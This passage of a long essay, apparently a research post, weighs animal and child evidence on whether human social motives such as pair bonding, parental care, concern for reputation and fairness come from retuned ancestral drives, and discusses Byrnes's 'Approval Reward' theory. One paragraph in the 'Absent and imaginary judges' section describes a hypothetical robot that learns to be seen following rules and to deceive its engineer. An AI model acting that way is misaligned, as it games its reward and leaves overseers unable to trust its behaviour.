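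All 11 treated males spent more time huddling with their partner than with the stranger. Only 12 of the 20 control males did, about as many as expected by chance. In nine of the controls, the injection had missed the ventral pallidum, and Lim and colleagues moved these males into a control group after the behavioural tests. It would have been better to plan this group in advance. Still, some of these males had extra receptors outside the ventral pallidum and did not form a reliable preference, which suggests that the location of the receptors matters.

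The researchers then gave all the males a drug that blocks one type of receptor for dopamine, a signal the brain uses to learn from reward. The males with added vasopressin receptors lost their preference. The two species have this type of dopamine receptor in much the same places, so the added vasopressin receptors seem to work through a reward system that meadow voles already had. Lim and colleagues propose that the vasopressin receptors link the pleasure of mating to the recognition of a particular female by smell, so that the male learns to value her. If so, the bond comes from ordinary value learning, but an innate setting determines whether the male can learn to value a particular individual.

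This result is very close to what the retuning view describes. The treated and untreated males belonged to the same species and grew up in the same laboratory, so neither cortex nor upbringing can explain the difference. Their adult brains were also ready to use the extra receptors. Some untreated meadow voles preferred their partners, and the species already has a small amount of V1a in the ventral pallidum. The results show that a change of this size would have been enough to produce prairie voles' bonds, but they don't prove that the bonds evolved that way.

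The ventral pallidum is in the forebrain, not in the hypothalamus or brainstem. Byrnes can accept this, since he allows that regions that learn can have innate settings. But a map of only the hypothalamus and brainstem in these two species would miss an innate difference that determines whether a male bonds with his mate.

### A receptor that voles can do without

Oxytocin, a hormone similar to vasopressin, seemed to have an equally clear role in bonding. According to the review *Advancing insights into the neuroendocrine basis of socio-sexual interactions in mammals*, prairie voles have denser oxytocin receptors in reward areas than promiscuous montane voles, whose receptors are more concentrated in areas that control sexual behaviour. Infusing oxytocin into prairie voles made them form bonds, and blocking its receptor with drugs prevented this.

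In *Oxytocin receptor is not required for social attachment in prairie voles*, Berendzen, Sharma and colleagues (2023) tested this by removing the receptor altogether. They used the gene-editing technique CRISPR to disrupt the receptor's gene in three separate lines of prairie voles, and confirmed that a chemical that normally binds to the receptor no longer did so anywhere in the animals' brains. Males and females from all three lines lived with a normal partner for a week and then chose between that partner and a stranger. They huddled with their partners about as much as normal voles do. Most also attacked strangers, though in one line the males were not reliably more aggressive to strangers than to their partners.

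The voles without the receptor also became parents. Mice without it can't release milk, and all their pups die soon after birth. Some of the vole mothers raised pups to weaning, but fewer pups per litter survived and the pups weighed less. So the receptor helps somewhat with nursing, even though the voles' willingness to care for their young did not depend on it.

Berendzen and colleagues suggest several explanations for the conflict with earlier work. The blocking drugs may also act on other receptors. Oxytocin might also influence bonding through the V1a receptor, which it can activate. Or an animal that never has the oxytocin receptor may develop another route to the same behaviour, whereas an adult that suddenly loses it has no time to adjust. The team found no sign of compensation in the amounts of oxytocin and vasopressin, but couldn't exclude subtler changes.

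Losing the receptor does have some effect. *Loss of oxytocin receptor function disrupts neural signatures of pair bonding* describes recordings from the nucleus accumbens, another part of the reward system, while voles without the receptor met potential mates. Females were less friendly than usual when they first sniffed an unfamiliar male, and their nucleus accumbens responded less. Males were friendlier than usual towards unfamiliar females. The females' affection for their partners, and the brain activity that accompanied it, still increased over time.

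Animals can therefore bond without a component that seemed essential, at least if they develop without it. In any species, including ours, a receptor that is dense in one animal and sparse in another is a reasonable place to look for a difference in motive, but only an experiment can show what the receptor contributes. The vasopressin result is stronger evidence than a receptor map because Lim and colleagues changed the receptor and the behaviour changed. But they too worked on adults, and Berendzen and colleagues recommend breeding voles without V1a to test whether they can still bond.

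### How fast new machinery can appear

North American deer mice make it harder to argue that evolution, though it adjusts receptors easily, had too little time to build anything new in the human lineage. The common deer mouse is promiscuous, and its males generally don't help raise the young. Its close relative the oldfield mouse mates for life, and both parents care for the pups.

Niepoth, Merritt and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of a novel adrenal cell type that promotes parental care*, traced part of the difference to the adrenal glands, which make stress hormones and some sex hormones. Relative to body weight, an adult oldfield mouse's adrenals are about six times as heavy as a deer mouse's. The outer part of the gland normally has three layers of cells, but in oldfield mice it has a fourth, called the *zona inaudita* ("previously unheard-of zone"). Its cells make large amounts of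 an enzyme that helps convert progesterone into the hormone 20α-OHP. According to Science Media Centre Spain's *New cell type promotes parental care in mice* (2024), the gene for this enzyme is about 3,200 times as active in oldfield mice as in deer mice.

The researchers gave the hormone to mice of both species and watched how they treated pups about twenty hours later. Both species became more nurturing. Among the promiscuous deer mice, 17% of those given the hormone groomed pups and carried them back to the nest, compared with none of those that didn't get it. The effect was modest, but a single dose may have less effect than a gland that produces the hormone all the time.

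The team estimated from the number of mutations separating the species that the new cell type evolved within the past 20,000 years. The human and chimpanzee lineages split roughly six million years ago. Mice breed faster, so generations are a fairer measure than years. If oldfield mice have three generations a year, they had 60,000 in that time, while the human lineage has had about 200,000 since the split, even at 30 years each. Selection is less efficient in small populations, and early humans were much rarer than mice, but lack of time is no longer a good argument against new innate machinery in humans.

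It is less clear what kind of machinery evolved. The new cell type is in a gland, not in the brain. A product of the hormone acts on an existing type of receptor for GABA, the brain's main inhibitory signal. Deer mice lack the new cells, but the hormone still made some of them more parental, so their brains must already have contained circuits that could respond to it. On the definitions used here, this is retuning, because a new cell type outside the brain turned up an old circuit within it. The case shows that a new cell type can evolve quickly, but not that a new circuit can.

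Studies of the hypothalamus suggest a similar pattern. *Cellular evolution of the hypothalamic preoptic area of behaviorally divergent deer mice* compares a monogamous and a promiscuous species cell by cell in a region that governs mating and parenting. Many of the cells in both species matched known types in the laboratory mouse. Four types differed in number, and three of these have clear links to parenting. The promiscuous species also produces about three times as much vasopressin messenger RNA, and earlier work had linked the region of the genome containing the vasopressin gene to differences in nest-building.

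Even within one species, the same cells can support very different behaviour. Scientific American's *A Command Center in the Mammalian Brain Orchestrates Parenting Behaviors* describes work by Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard on about 6,000 neurons in the mouse hypothalamus. Virgin male mice usually attack pups, but groom them if experimenters switch on these neurons. The circuit is nearly identical in both sexes. *Cell Type-Specific Hormonal Signaling Configures Hypothalamic Circuits for Parenting* (Logeman, Horvath and colleagues, 2025), a preprint from the same laboratory, reports that male hormones alter cells in this region in ways that promote aggression towards pups. In nursing mothers, a separate group of cells becomes active and increases care through the same region.

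Both hormones and experience influence parenting. The review *Neural circuits for mammalian parental behaviour* explains that virgin mice can learn to look after pups through repeated contact with them or by watching an experienced mother. Species might therefore differ in parenting partly because their young see their parents behave differently. The hormone experiment avoids this problem because it changed the behaviour of animals that had already grown up.

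### Separate changes to separate motives

The evidence on the new cells is about parental care, although the headline of the press release from Columbia's Zuckerman Institute, *Some Mice May Owe Their Monogamy*, suggests that the cells explain why oldfield mice stay with one mate. Neuroanatomist Fernando Martínez García, who assessed the work for Science Media Centre Spain, notes that the hormone did not affect whether mice preferred their partners. He finds this puzzling because he considers pair bonding and parental care inseparable in mammals.

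The vole experiment suggests that pair bonding and paternal care can vary independently. Male meadow voles with extra V1a receptors bonded with their partners. They approached pups sooner than other males did, but did not lick, groom or retrieve them more. Lim and colleagues tested only six males per group for this, so they could have missed a small effect. They also note that wild prairie voles from both Illinois and Kansas form pair bonds, but only those from Illinois show high levels of paternal care.

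So in one group of rodents a change increased bonding without much effect on parenting, and in another a change increased parenting without affecting bonding. Related social motives can therefore have separate controls, even when they might seem to come from a general fondness for company. This makes it harder to explain most of human social life with a single old circuit, but it is less of a problem for Byrnes, who expects many circuits.

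These cases support the retuning view, but they don't show how often evolution retunes a social drive, because researchers chose these species for their large differences in social behaviour. None of these rodents acquired a much larger cortex along with its new motive. The human cortex did grow, so on the conserved-drive view that growth could explain human social motives, an explanation that isn't available for the voles.

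### Wolves and dogs with the same upbringing

Dogs are unusually attached to people, and people have bred them for at least 15,000 years. A pet dog and a wild wolf also live very different lives, so a fair comparison has to begin when they are puppies. In 2005 József Topál and colleagues reported that hand-raised wolves, tested at 16 weeks, did not distinguish between a familiar person and a stranger, but dogs did. They concluded that dogs had evolved the capacity to become attached to humans after domestication. However, the wolves had moved to an animal park up to two months before the test, while the dogs still lived with their caregivers.

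Hansen Wheat, Larsson and colleagues (2022), in *Human‐directed attachment behavior in wolves suggests standing ancestral variation*, raised 10 wolves and 12 Alaskan huskies in the same way from 10 days old. Caregivers stayed with them around the clock for the first two months. At 23 weeks, each animal went through a version of the Strange Situation Test, which psychologists developed to study human infants. In seven two-minute episodes, a caregiver and a stranger took turns entering and leaving a room, and observers recorded whether the animal greeted, followed or stayed close to each of them.

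Wolves and dogs both greeted the caregiver more warmly than the stranger, touched her more, and explored more when she was there. Both also followed the caregiver more than the stranger when she left, and this difference was larger in dogs. The wolves paced for much of the test, but less when the caregiver came back. They also crouched and tucked their tails when the stranger was present, which the dogs hardly did.

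Gácsi, Miklósi and Topál (2023), in *Comment on “Human‐directed attachment behaviour in wolves”*, reject the conclusion that the wolves were attached the way dogs are. They object that the test took place in a familiar room, though it is supposed to cause mild stress by using an unfamiliar one. They also object that the animals had shared several caregivers, so none had its own, and that all the dogs came from two litters. Finally, they argue that a wolf afraid of strangers will prefer a familiar person whether or not it is attached to that person. This last objection seems the strongest, given how the wolves crouched. But Lenkei, Újváry and colleagues (2020), in *Adult, intensively socialized wolves show features of attachment behaviour to their handler*, found that adult wolves also showed more stress when their handler walked away than when a stranger did, which is harder to explain by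 fear of the stranger.

Whether the wolves' behaviour meets the full definition of attachment matters less for the question of where motives come from. Gácsi and colleagues agree that intensively socialised young wolves form an affectionate bond with the person who raises them. Lenkei and colleagues suggest that this bond draws on the one wolves form with members of their pack. If so, an old social drive can be directed at a member of another species when the animal grows up with one, much as Harlow's infant monkeys took to a block of wood covered in terry cloth.

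Dogs differ most clearly from wolves in how they treat people they don't know. Hansen Wheat and colleagues cite evidence that dogs' extreme sociability towards humans has a genetic basis, and in their own study the dogs and wolves had met strangers on the same schedule. A reduced fear of strangers would be another case of retuning. But domestication and human company don't always make an animal respond to people as dogs do. In *Domestication and exposure to human social stimuli are not sufficient*, Gábor, Pérez Fraga and colleagues (2024) gave the same kind of test to young pigs and dogs kept as companions. Only the dogs behaved differently towards their owner and a stranger on the measures of attachment.

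### Chimpanzees raised in human homes

Psychologists have tried the same thing with chimpanzees. In the early 1930s Winthrop and Luella Kellogg raised a young chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their baby son. From the late 1940s Keith and Catherine Hayes raised another, Viki, in their home and put much of their effort into teaching her to speak. Both animals had surroundings something like a human child's, but a chimpanzee's cortex and innate rewards.

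Suppose a chimpanzee raised this way never cared what visitors thought of her. The reason couldn't be that she had never been among people who care about such things. But it could still be a limited world model, a missing reward or a badly tuned one, so all three views would remain possible. Lim and colleagues could separate drive from cortex because they changed a receptor in one small area and left the rest of the brain alone, but nobody has done anything comparable in an ape.

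A positive result would be more informative. If a home-raised chimpanzee came to care about her reputation for its own sake, that motive would not require a larger cortex or a new reward circuit. But she would depend on her human family for food, so an experimenter would first have to show that she wasn't behaving well just to be fed.

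## Concern for reputation

Chimpanzees keep track of who is worth working with. Engelmann and colleagues cite an experiment by Melis, Hare and Tomasello in which chimpanzees chose partners who had collaborated well over those who had collaborated poorly. From about six months, human infants also judge others, preferring a puppet that helped another puppet to one that hindered it. Humans therefore share the tendency to judge others with chimpanzees, but the desire to be judged well might be specific to humans.

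*Being watched* separates the effect of being watched from the effect of having other people present. In 1898 Triplett found that cyclists rode faster against one another than against a clock, but this does not show concern for reputation.

### What an audience changes

Besides the theft test, Engelmann and colleagues gave some of the 5-year-olds a spare sticker, which they could keep or leave for a child who would play later. The children left it in 28% of cases when watched and in 11% when alone. With 24 children in each condition, this was only a trend (p = 0.07), so the drop in theft is the better evidence. The watcher was another child, usually about six, so fear of an adult's punishment is an unlikely explanation. But watchers and players attended the same day-care centre, so a child had some practical reason not to be known as a thief. The researchers also let chimpanzees pull food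 into a neighbour's reach, and the chimpanzees did so in 34% of cases when watched and 36% when not.

A later experiment, *The effects of being watched on resource acquisition in chimpanzees and human children* (2016), separated the effect of being watched from the effects of company and competition. Each participant worked for resources near a companion who wasn't watching, one who only watched, or one who was doing the same task. Children and chimpanzees both worked harder against a competitor, but only the children also worked harder when the companion just watched.

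Chimpanzees respond to others, but mainly as rivals. Cronin, Pieper and colleagues (2014), in *Problem Solving in the Presence of Others*, found that fifteen semi-wild chimpanzees obtained fewer rewards when others were present than when alone. Low-ranking chimpanzees also consider whether a dominant animal can see a piece of food before they go for it. The dominant animal may take the food or punish them, so they have good reason to be careful even if they don't care what it thinks of them.

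An audience can change how well chimpanzees perform, but it is hard to tell whether concern for reputation is the cause. Lin, Muramatsu and Yamamoto (2024), in *Audience presence influences cognitive task performance in chimpanzees*, analysed six years of records from six chimpanzees that touched numerals on a screen in ascending order. With more experimenters in the room, the chimpanzees did worse on the easiest task and better on the hardest, which required them to remember the numerals' positions after the numerals disappeared. Strangers made no difference. The researchers think the chimpanzees might care more about the judgment of people they know, but they also suggest that an audience distracts the chimpanzees or makes the food seem more valuable. The experimenters ran the feeder, so their presence could easily have affected the chimpanzees' interest in food.

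Children's concern for reputation extends beyond behaving well in front of a witness. According to *The Emergence of Lying for Reputational Concerns in 5-Year-Olds*, 5-year-olds are less likely to cheat in a guessing game, even when nobody is watching, if an adult has told them they have a good reputation. At about the same age, children who have kept most of their stickers exaggerate how many they shared when another child asks. Yet *Being honest won't pay* reports that children only begin to predict such lies from others at about seven. They seem to manage their reputations before they can explain why anyone would, although predicting a stranger's lie may just be harder than telling one.

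### A fish with a reputation

Cleaner wrasse are small reef fish that eat parasites off larger "client" fish. They can also cheat by biting a client and eating its mucus. *The Origin of Social Evaluation, Social Eavesdropping, Reputation Formation, Image Scoring* reports that clients spend more time near a cleaner they have watched cooperating than near one they haven't seen at work. A cleaner that is being watched can therefore gain future meals by cooperating.

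Binning, Rey and colleagues (2017), in *Reputation management promotes strategic adjustment of service quality in cleaner wrasse*, explain that cleaner wrasse from reefs with many cleaners and clients generally cooperate more in front of bystanders. But some exploit their good reputation by stroking a small resident client, which attracts other fish, and then biting the newcomers. An injection of the stress hormone cortisol can produce the same pattern.

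Young cleaners can learn some of this by watching. In *Juvenile cleaner fish can socially learn the consequences of cheating* (Truskanov, Emery and Bshary, 2020), juveniles watched adults interact with model clients and cooperated more after seeing clients flee from a cheat. Food is the only reward needed to explain this. Through ordinary value learning, the fish come to treat onlookers as a cue that biting now will mean fewer meals later.

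An audience can even make an animal less generous. *Marmoset prosociality is intentional* describes an experiment in which marmosets shared more food with the young when no other group member was present, perhaps because no one else would feed the young. Better behaviour in front of others is therefore poor evidence of caring what they think, in children as much as in fish. The most useful experiments are those in which being well thought of brings no other benefit.

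### From compassion to wanting to be liked

Byrnes once treated the wish to be liked as a separate innate drive. Such a drive would require the steering subsystem to detect that someone is pleased *with you*, but its signals can at most indicate that someone is pleased. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, he argues that the timing of the compassion circuit's firing solves this problem.

He begins with a detector in the brainstem for being looked at, which would be useful to many animals. A mouse hiding from a fox, for example, should run once the fox turns towards it. In people, he thinks, eye contact both switches on the "thinking of a conspecific" flag and causes a jolt of arousal, which makes the compassion circuit respond strongly to how the other person seems to feel. If Zoe looks you in the eye, turns her face to you in sunglasses, or walks up and says hello, she is almost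 certainly thinking about you. The circuit is therefore most active when the other person's attention is on you, so you learn to want them to feel good at those moments.

The simplified product from earlier (arousal × friend-or-enemy value × perceived pleasure) shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose Zoe counts as a friend at 0.5 and seems pleased at 0.8. If meeting her eyes produces arousal of 0.9, her pleasure gives you a reward of 0.36. If hearing her laugh across the room produces arousal of 0.1, the reward is 0.04. With enough experience, the learned values approach these rewards, and your desire for Zoe to be pleased while attending to you is nine times as strong as your desire for her to be pleased in general. For someone whose arousal is 0.5 in both situations, both rewards are 0.20.

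Byrnes therefore predicts that people with generally low arousal, such as thrill-seekers, will lean towards admiration over compassion, because little short of eye contact arouses them. He hasn't checked this and doesn't consider it a strong prediction.

The arousal term also affects whose approval matters. Byrnes used to think that people want to be liked by those they like, but now he thinks that whose approval they want depends on how high the stakes feel. His 9-year-old son works hard to impress his parents, but hardly cared that a 4-year-old idolised him. That fits the theory, but the boy could also behave this way because he has learned that his parents control the treats.

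The derivation has a gap, because strictly the circuit produces a want for pleased people who are attending to you, whatever has pleased them. If a colleague has just won a raffle and is smiling at everyone she meets, the circuit would reward you for catching her eye, although her pleasure has nothing to do with you. Byrnes accepts that bringing Zoe good news is likewise rewarding in itself, whatever it does for her opinion of you. To want a good reputation, you also have to learn that people are usually glad to see someone they think well of. A child could easily learn this, but the extra step matters for the test of persistence. If reputation gets its value by predicting pleased faces, it should lose that value when it stops predicting them, unless something like the deference to predictors described earlier protects it.

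### Absent and imaginary judges

People care about the opinions of those who aren't there, and Byrnes attributes this to learned predictors. *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* describes Approval Reward as strongest when two people are attending to each other and then spreading to similar situations, including ones where you only imagine what another person would think. For example, someone saving for a car gives up small pleasures now for a reward months away. Byrnes thinks pride keeps most savers going, because they feel good the same day when they tell their friends about the plan or imagine telling them.

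People can also want the approval of someone who isn't real or present. Engelmann and colleagues cite work by Piazza, Bering and Ingram in which 6-year-olds behaved better with an imaginary person present than when unobserved. Adults may measure themselves against a film character or a historical figure, and Byrnes suspects that many people who defy the opinions around them are seeking the approval of such a figure. He has noticed that when someone important to him compliments one of his blog posts, he wants to reread it at once, and he now believes that he is imagining that person enjoying each paragraph.

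Byrnes guesses that some people get small rewards from imagined approval ten thousand times a day, mostly without noticing, though nobody has counted. If people can reward themselves by daydreaming, they might have no reason to earn anyone's real approval. Byrnes answers that imagined approval is much less rewarding than real approval.

Because the reward can respond to thoughts, it has different effects from an outside reward for good conduct. Byrnes imagines an engineer who secretly presses a reward button whenever she notices her robot following the rules. He expects the robot to learn to want to be *noticed* following them, and to deceive her when it can. A person with Approval Reward, by contrast, can feel bad just from considering a shameful plan, before doing anything that others could discover. If this is right, it could explain why the 5-year-olds with a good reputation to maintain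 cheated less when nobody was watching. But those children may also have suspected that the adult would find out.

### Why chimpanzees seem indifferent

Byrnes suggests that even rodents may have the compassion circuit, and chimpanzees can evidently tell when others are watching. If the wish to be liked follows from this circuit and this ability, chimpanzees should have it.

The conserved-drive view would be easiest to defend if chimpanzees had the reward but too weak a model of other minds to apply it to reputation. Tomasello has argued that chimpanzees can't think about another individual evaluating their intentions. But Byrnes's derivation requires little understanding. An animal has to notice that someone is looking at it and tell whether they seem pleased, without having to think about what they think of it. If human infants already feel a glimmer of pride in their first year, as *The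 emergence of emotionally modern humans* proposes, a chimpanzee's limited grasp of other minds is a poor explanation for having no wish for approval at all. It better explains why chimpanzees might enjoy a friendly look but not worry about what a witness will think of them afterwards.

The onlooker's attitude matters too. Engelmann and colleagues recorded whether the chimpanzees pulled the rope, but not whether the high-ranking male minded. He may not have cared that a low-ranking female lost some grapes, in which case even a chimpanzee that badly wanted his approval had no reason to hold back. The children, by contrast, had grown up among people who disapprove of theft.

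Alternatively, chimpanzees may have the circuit, but eye contact may affect it less. Nettle, Cronin and Bateson (2013), in *Responses of chimpanzees to cues of conspecific observation*, laid out peanuts and pieces of carrot near a larger-than-life picture of a chimpanzee's face, or near the same picture cut into sixteen pieces and shuffled. Eight chimpanzees took an average of 19 seconds to pick up a peanut in front of the face and 13 seconds in front of the shuffled picture, but the difference was not reliable. A second experiment, with eleven chimpanzees and bright orange eyes added to the face, showed no clear effect either.

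This is weak evidence of indifference to being watched. The chimpanzees didn't look reliably more at the faces than at the shuffled pictures, so they may never have taken the faces for onlookers. *Watching eyes do not stop dogs stealing food* reports no effect in dogs either, and notes that some researchers doubt how robust the effect is even in humans, although a recent meta-analysis found that pictures of eyes do reduce antisocial behaviour. Nettle and colleagues cite more relevant earlier research, which found that faces draw chimpanzees' attention less strongly than ours and that chimpanzees don't keep returning to the eyes as people do. If meeting Zoe's eyes produced arousal of only 0.2, her pleasure would be worth 0.08 instead of 0.36, and other wants would usually outweigh it, which would be a clear case of retuning.

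Chimpanzees may instead lack a circuit that humans have. Evidence for a separate human approval circuit would count against Byrnes's derivation, whose main advantage is that it doesn't need one. So far, the evidence for this explanation is mostly the absence of a behaviour, which the other two explanations also account for. Chimpanzees may also care about being feared rather than approved of. Byrnes proposes a separate innate drive to be feared, which would lead animals to seek dominance. This drive might contribute to chimpanzees' displays and their extra effort against rivals, though the chimpanzees studied by Engelmann and colleagues didn't steal more in front of the high-ranking male.

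An experiment could help separate these explanations. Stijovic and colleagues note that researchers already measure social reward in other primates by how much food an animal will give up for it. Researchers could offer a chimpanzee a choice between food and the friendly attention of a groupmate, and measure the chimpanzee's pupils, which Byrnes says track arousal to within about a second. If the chimpanzee gave up food for the attention but ignored what witnesses might think later, the limit would seem to be in its world model. If its pupils hardly changed when the groupmate looked at it, retuning would be more likely. If it was aroused by the attention and could tell that the groupmate was pleased, but still wouldn't give up any food, that would be evidence against the derivation. For now, I think retuning is slightly more likely, because chimpanzees are known to differ from humans in how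 they look at eyes, though nobody has shown that this difference affects what they want.

### A good name as a means

Cannell's view that people want status for the influence it brings would make all these mechanisms unnecessary. Byrnes partly agrees. In *Social status part 2/2*, he points out that whoever leads an interaction gets to choose the restaurant and the topic of conversation, so people have a reason to want to lead, whatever else they want.

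He compares this to staying away from cliffs. People do so because they know a fall would hurt and because they have an innate fear of heights. Either reason would keep most of us from the edge, so we can't tell from the behaviour which one is at work. In other cases only one of them applies. People avoid playing with loaded guns only because they have learned what guns do, and they avoid large harmless spiders even when they know there is no danger. To show that approval is more than a means, one would need a case like the harmless spider, in which people want approval even though it can't get them anything.

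Acts of principle that damage a person's reputation are a possible example. Suppose an accountant reports a fraud and loses her job, most of her friends and any chance of similar work. If she valued her good name only for power or money, she made a terrible choice. A defender of Cannell's view could reply that she misjudged the consequences, or hoped for a better reputation among other people later. That must be true of some whistleblowers. The reply is less convincing for a man who turns down a bribe, tells nobody, and lets his colleagues think he lost the contract through incompetence.

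Value learning is a better reply. Honesty may have been rewarded so often in the man's past that it now has a value of its own, which one bad outcome won't erase. He may also be getting approval from an imagined judge, like the woman who returns wallets, and this is just as hard to rule out in his case. The accountant may have felt sorry for the people who were losing their savings and not thought about approval at all.

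Good deeds can also damage a reputation in more ordinary ways. *No good deed goes unpunished*, a review of the social costs of helping, explains that people look for the motive behind a kind act and sometimes decide that it differs from the apparent one. Someone who gives generously may seem to be showing off. If he wanted a good name only for its uses, he should stop once he sees that giving makes people suspicious. Some people probably do stop, and others carry on. These cases make it hard to believe that reputation is only ever a means, but they don't show that people carry on because of an innate reward for approval.

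### Praise and money in the brain

Brain imaging may not settle whether social approval is rewarding in itself. Researchers show people signs of approval while scanning their brains and look for increased activity in the striatum, a region that also responds to money. Stijovic and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Izuma and colleagues as an example of research on approval as a reward. *The emergence of emotionally modern humans* mentions that when Western adults talk about themselves, the same brain regions become active as when they expect something delicious to eat.

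These findings suggest that people value approval, and that the brain processes it partly in the same places as other things they value. The findings can't show whether this value is innate. Money is the clearest example of the problem, because it engages the striatum even though people have to learn to value it. The striatum belongs to Byrnes's learning subsystem, where learned values and primary rewards come together. After ten visits with sweets, the grandfather's doorbell could also activate a child's striatum. Scans could therefore look very similar for a person who was born wanting approval and one who learned that approval leads to good things.

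Overlap in brain activity is also a coarse measure. Each point in a typical scan averages over many neurons, so praise and money could activate different neurons in the same small area. Measuring how much effort or money people will spend to get approval can't show whether the desire for it is inherited, because people also work and pay for things they have learned to want.

Finding where the signal starts would be more informative. If Approval Reward exists, small groups of cells in the hypothalamus or brainstem should respond when someone seems pleased while attending to you, before that person's approval has brought you anything else. Ordinary scanners have trouble distinguishing groups of cells that small.

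## Fairness

A child may object when her brother gets more sweets than she does, and she may feel uneasy when she gets more. Economists call these reactions disadvantageous and advantageous inequity aversion. They correspond roughly to envy and guilt, and an animal could have one without the other.

Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, put both into one formula. For two people, the value of an outcome to one of them is

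U = x − a × max(y − x, 0) − b × max(x − y, 0)

where x is her own payoff and y is the other person's. The number a measures how much she dislikes being behind, and b how much she dislikes being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that b is at least 0, less than 1 and no larger than a.

Suppose a woman with a = 0.8 and b = 0.3 shares ten coins with another person. If she gets 2 and the other person gets 8, the outcome is worth 2 − 0.8 × 6 = −2.8 to her. If she gets 8 and the other person gets 2, it is worth 8 − 0.3 × 6 = 6.2. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a split and the other accepts or refuses it. A refusal leaves both with nothing, which is worth 0 to her, so she would refuse an offer of 2 coins. In general, a responder refuses any share below a/(1 + 2a), which for her is about 31%. If her a were 0, the threshold would be zero and she would accept a single coin.

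The formula describes what people choose but doesn't explain where a and b come from. They could be settings of an innate circuit, or summarise a mixture of older reactions and learned rules.

### Grapes and cucumbers

In 2003, Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal reported that capuchin monkeys seem to dislike getting less than another monkey. Five females traded tokens with an experimenter for pieces of cucumber. When the neighbouring monkey got a grape for her token, the monkey offered cucumber was more likely to refuse to trade, leave the cucumber uneaten or throw it at the experimenter. But Radovanović, Lorskens and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bonobos respond aversively to unequal reward distributions* that the monkeys also refused more often when the experimenter put the grape in an empty room next door.

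The refusals are also odd under Fehr and Schmidt's formula. Suppose a cucumber is worth 1 and a grape 3. Accepting the cucumber gives the monkey 1 − 2a, and refusing it gives her −3a, because her neighbour keeps the grape. Refusing is worse for every value of a, since she loses the cucumber and widens the gap. Oberliessen and Kalenscher (2019), in *Social and Non-social Mechanisms of Inequity Aversion in Non-human Animals*, stress how much depends on whether the neighbour keeps the grape. In the ultimatum game a refusal makes both players equal, but here it hurts only the one who refuses. The monkey may be protesting in the hope of better treatment, or the sight of a grape may have put her off cucumber.

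Later studies gave mixed results. Two research groups that each tested six or seven capuchins found no effect, while a third that tested thirteen did. Of six studies with chimpanzees, one found the effect in the whole group, one only in males, and one only in females, while three found no effect. Real differences between the sexes could produce this pattern, but so could chance in small samples.

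### Disappointment with a person

An animal that sees a grape and gets a cucumber may be disappointed whether or not anyone else gets the grape. It may also be disappointed with the experimenter, who could have given it the grape and didn't. In 2017, a team led by Jan Engelmann tested the second idea with nine chimpanzees. The chimpanzee always got the worse food, while the better food went either to a partner or to an empty room. A person handed out the food in some sessions and a machine did in others. The chimpanzees refused the food more often when it came from a person, and the partner's presence made no difference. According to Radovanović and colleagues, *Social disappointment and partner presence affect long-tailed macaque refusal behaviour* (Titchener, Thiriau and colleagues, 2023) reported similar results from a similar test.

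If this explanation is right, the chimpanzees had expectations about how a person would treat them but weren't comparing themselves with a neighbour. The experiment can't show whether these expectations were ordinary predictions about food or the beginnings of a concern with how others regard them.

*No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals* (Ritov, Völter and colleagues, 2024) is the largest analysis so far. It uses the original data from 23 of 30 eligible studies, with 60,430 observations of 302 animals from 18 species. In every study, an animal could accept or refuse what it was offered. Animals had about 29% higher odds of refusing when a partner was treated better, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a 3% fall to a 72% rise. Showing the animal a better food, whether or not a partner got it, raised the odds of refusal by 67%, a statistically significant effect. Among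 conditions in which the animal saw a better food, the odds were almost the same whether or not a partner got it, with an interval from 32% lower to 41% higher.

This is good evidence that the famous capuchin result doesn't hold for cooperative animals in general, but weaker evidence about any one species. For capuchins, the last comparison used only 30 animals, and a partner raised the odds of refusal by 39%, with an interval from 14% lower odds to more than double. The analyses of disappointment were also exploratory rather than registered in advance, and Engelmann was on the research team. But only one of the seven studies whose data the team couldn't get had reported inequity aversion, so the missing data probably wouldn't have changed the result.

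Radovanović and colleagues published contrary evidence the following spring. They gave six bonobos the token task with both kinds of food always visible, and pooled the results with those of an earlier study that used the same method. The odds that a bonobo would trade were about three times as high when its partner got the same food as when the partner got something better. The bonobos still rarely refused outright, doing so in 57 of the 1,138 new trials.

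They then repeated Engelmann's experiment with the machine. This time the bonobos refused most when the machine gave the better food to a partner, as inequity aversion predicts but disappointment with a person does not. But when a person handed out the food, the partner's presence didn't have this effect, and the researchers say they have no plausible explanation. Only three bonobos worked with the machine, and the team had to repeat one condition after adjusting the apparatus. Bonobos may well differ from chimpanzees here, but three animals are too few to conclude that they do.

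Results from other kinds of tasks are also mixed. Studies of dogs often report inequity aversion, but Ritov and colleagues left them out because most count how many commands a dog obeys before it stops. They also left out tasks in which animals earn food together. In one such study, *Exploring the Cognitive Capacities of Japanese Macaques in a Cooperation Game*, macaques showed more stress and aggression after getting the smaller share, though they may have been expecting the larger reward they could see.

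There is even less evidence that animals dislike getting more than others. The review *Inequity aversion in dogs* says that researchers don't typically observe this in other species and cites one possible example in chimpanzees.

### Children in seven societies

Blake, McAuliffe and colleagues (2015), in *The ontogeny of fairness in seven societies*, tested 866 pairs of children aged 4 to 15 in Canada, India, Mexico, Peru, Senegal, Uganda and the United States. Two children sat facing each other across an apparatus that held food treats. One of them could accept or reject the division of treats, and if that child rejected it, neither got anything. Some divisions were equal, with one treat each. The unequal ones gave the deciding child one treat and the other child four, or the reverse.

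In all seven societies, children came to reject divisions that gave them less. They did so by age 4 to 6 in the United States and Canada, but only by about 10 in Mexico, where the researchers tested Maya children in a small village. Only children in the United States, Canada and Uganda also came to reject divisions that gave them *more*, and they did so several years later. The Ugandan schools had frequent contact with Western teachers and researchers, which may have influenced the children. Children in the other four societies might develop the same reaction as adolescents or adults.

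A child who rejects one treat to stop another child from getting four may have an early sense of fairness. Blake and colleagues also consider that the child may want to keep a rival from getting ahead, and earlier research suggested that Western 4-year-olds reject such offers out of spite. If rivalry is the motive, the Maya children may have been slower to object because they mostly knew their partners and competed less with them.

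A child who sees four treats and gets one could also be disappointed no matter who gets the four. The equal divisions contained no larger pile, so this study, like the original capuchin study, can't separate disappointment from comparison with a partner. Ritov and colleagues cite two other studies that tested people with procedures equivalent to the animal ones. In those studies, people reacted to a better-treated partner more strongly than disappointment could explain. Fewer studies therefore support that difference between people and other animals than support the children's refusals.

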